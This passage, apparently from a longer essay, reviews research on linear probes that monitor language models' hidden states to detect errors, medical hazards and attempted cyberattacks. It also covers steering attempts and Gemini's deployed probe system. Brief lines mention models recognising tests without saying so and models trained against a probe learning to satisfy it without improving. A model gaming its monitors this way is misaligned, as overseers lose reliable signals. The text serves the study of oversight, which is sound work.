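A supervisor who already has the model's output probabilities needs a probe only if it adds information to them. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this by training linear probes to predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, which is a different kind of error from stating something false.

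In GPT-2, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. The correlation fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden state. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (43.8% to 75.8%), so most of what the probes detected was output confidence.

Entropy accounts for much of the correlation that remains after the standard controls. In Qwen2.5 7B, Carmichael found that those controls reduced the correlation from 0.650 to 0.240, and that adding entropy reduced it to 0.103. A supervisor with the token entropies that Mason and Anand propose would already have most of what this probe detects.

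The correlation that remains after the standard controls also varies between models that seem alike.

| Models | What they share | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B | Approximate size | 0.263 and 0.091 |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Number of layers and attention heads, and width | 0.313 and 0.093 |
| Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B | Training data, general training method and width | 0.246 and 0.106 |

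Carmichael attributes the differences to architecture and training together. All three Pythia runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended near 0.10, while six other Pythia models ended between 0.21 and 0.38. Mistral and Llama 3.1 have the same basic dimensions, so their difference must come from training or finer design details.

The two Pythia models in the table both had values near 0.3 early in training, so the larger one lost a signal it had. But its value rose back to 0.214 at step 64,000 of 143,000 before falling again. The gap between the two models therefore depends partly on when training stopped, and the paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. A model that loses this signal may also still have others. In controls using other models' hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B's own states still added a little when predicting its factual success.

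Carmichael then applied the Wikipedia probes to answers from three models on reading comprehension, medical exam questions and common misconceptions. The probe and output confidence each flagged the 20% of answers it ranked most suspect. The probe alone flagged 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and 6.6% and 4.1% in the other two.

In 1,000 answers with 200 errors, 10.9% to 13.4% is 22 to 27 errors that the probe caught and output confidence missed. Flagging answers at random would also catch some errors that confidence missed. Carmichael calculated a random baseline of 13.0% for GPT-2 on ordinary text, which implies that confidence caught 35% of the errors there. If confidence did equally well on these 1,000 answers, and the probe's flags overlapped with confidence's flags only by chance, the counts would be as follows.

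| Method | Answers flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 200 | 70 |
| Additional flags from the probe | 160 | 22–27 |
| Additional flags at random | 160 | 26 |

On these assumptions, the probe does no better than chance. Random flags would catch fewer errors on a task where confidence caught more, so the probe could still be useful there, but Carmichael did not calculate this baseline for each task. Confidence alone was also more precise than the probe at every flag rate, so someone with time to check another 160 answers might do better to check the next least confident ones.

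The probe was weakest on confident, fluent falsehoods about common misconceptions, where a supervisor would most want help. Its AUROCs there were 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

If a probe detects something the model's answer misses, the obvious next step is to steer the model towards the right answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretability without actionability* with 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

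Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. However, they calculated the gap by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, and the two measure different things. Their keyword search also missed warnings with unexpected wording, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the model's measured detection rate rose to 73%.

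The probe may have had some help as well. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A detector that knew only whether a doctor had written the case would score

AUROC = ½ (1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ≈ 0.83.

The probe scored well above this, but its AUROC among the doctors' cases alone would be more informative.

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards, including one on a second model, Steerling-8B. The table shows the main results.

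| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

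The last two methods steered Qwen at high strengths, using the difference between hazards it had detected and hazards it had missed. Even the best one left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. These counts also leave out harmless cases, where steering towards a warning could cause false alarms.

The hazards were in the text the model received, so these failures mostly belong in the top-right cell of the dosing table, where the remedy is to recheck. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag cases for human review, which avoids having to steer the model.

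False alarms then become the main drawback. Hazards made up 6% of the real patient messages. At that rate, a probe that catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages would flag 54 of the 60 hazards in 1,000 messages, along with 94 harmless messages, so almost two-thirds of its warnings would be false. That may be acceptable when a missed hazard could kill someone, but probably not for routine questions.

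### Checking a disputed answer or withdrawing it

An agent could also automatically withdraw its conclusion when it gets a warning. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that this can make an agent worse. Philosophers call an agent epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that the belief isn't justified. Even so, the agent may have good information that its self-assessment can't use.

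In Agolli's example, a reviewer warns an agent against 1,000 of its conclusions. The warnings are right 90% of the time, so 100 conclusions come from sound reasoning and 900 from unsound reasoning. The agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion and loses one for keeping an unsound one. Withdrawing everything scores 0, keeping everything scores −800, and keeping only the conclusions with the signal scores 50.

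The agent's self-assessment can't access that signal, but it uses a different one. It divides the 140 conclusions the agent keeps as follows.

| Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Rejects | 57 | 44 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it is wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where it disagrees with the agent's decision to keep a conclusion. A veto would change the outcome only in those 101 cases, so giving the self-assessment a veto would lower the score from 50 to 37 despite its overall accuracy.

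The self-assessment is still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose each check subtracts 0.2 points and reliably removes unsound conclusions before the agent reports them. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores 57 − 44 = 13, while checking them first scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lose more points than it saves.

Agolli chose these numbers to show what is possible, and the result depends on a very strong signal. If the signal were present for 75% of sound conclusions and 25% of unsound ones, its AUROC would be 0.75, which is typical of many correctness probes. Keeping the conclusions that have the signal would then score 75 − 225 = −150, which is worse than withdrawing everything. Checking those 300 conclusions before reporting them would score 75 − 60 = 15, so checking would still be worthwhile with this weaker signal.

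The argument also concerns sound reasoning, which differs from a right answer. An agent can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, or a false one by reasoning well from misleading evidence. Agolli acknowledges that existing probes track whether answers are right, and that nobody has yet shown that a model has the internal signal the argument depends on.

The same approach would work when the sufficiency and correctness signals disagree. If the model is probably right but hasn't been given the child's weight, the doctor can weigh the child without first deciding which signal to trust.

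### Probes in deployed systems

Google already uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect attempted cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that relies on the probe's score when it is very low or very high, and otherwise sends the prompt to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either method alone. The paper also reports that such a system can outperform the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Developers could build a sufficiency check the same way, with a probe for clear cases and a language model that judges the text for the rest.

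Anthropic has used internal signals to study its models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers probes for emotions and measurements of whether the model recognizes that it is being tested without saying so. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. These uses don't show whether a particular answer is right or whether the model had enough information to give it.

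In the Gemini work, Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones, and they had to change how the probes combine information across tokens. Similarly, cutoffs for probes that detect unanswerable questions or predict correctness often fail on new datasets, even when the probes still rank examples well. A hospital would therefore need labelled examples from its own cases to set a cutoff, and new ones whenever the model or the type of case changed. Training a model against a probe can also teach it to satisfy the probe without improving the behaviour the probe is meant to measure.

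Most users of commercial models can't run a probe, because they have no access to hidden states. Some providers share token probabilities, but Mason and Anand report that newer reasoning models often provide only text. Users can still give the question and the retrieved documents to a separate judge and ask whether the documents contain enough to answer. They can also ask the model itself whether its answer is correct. In one comparison by Orgad and colleagues, cited by Agolli, asking the model scored 0.74 and a probe on the answer scored 0.85.
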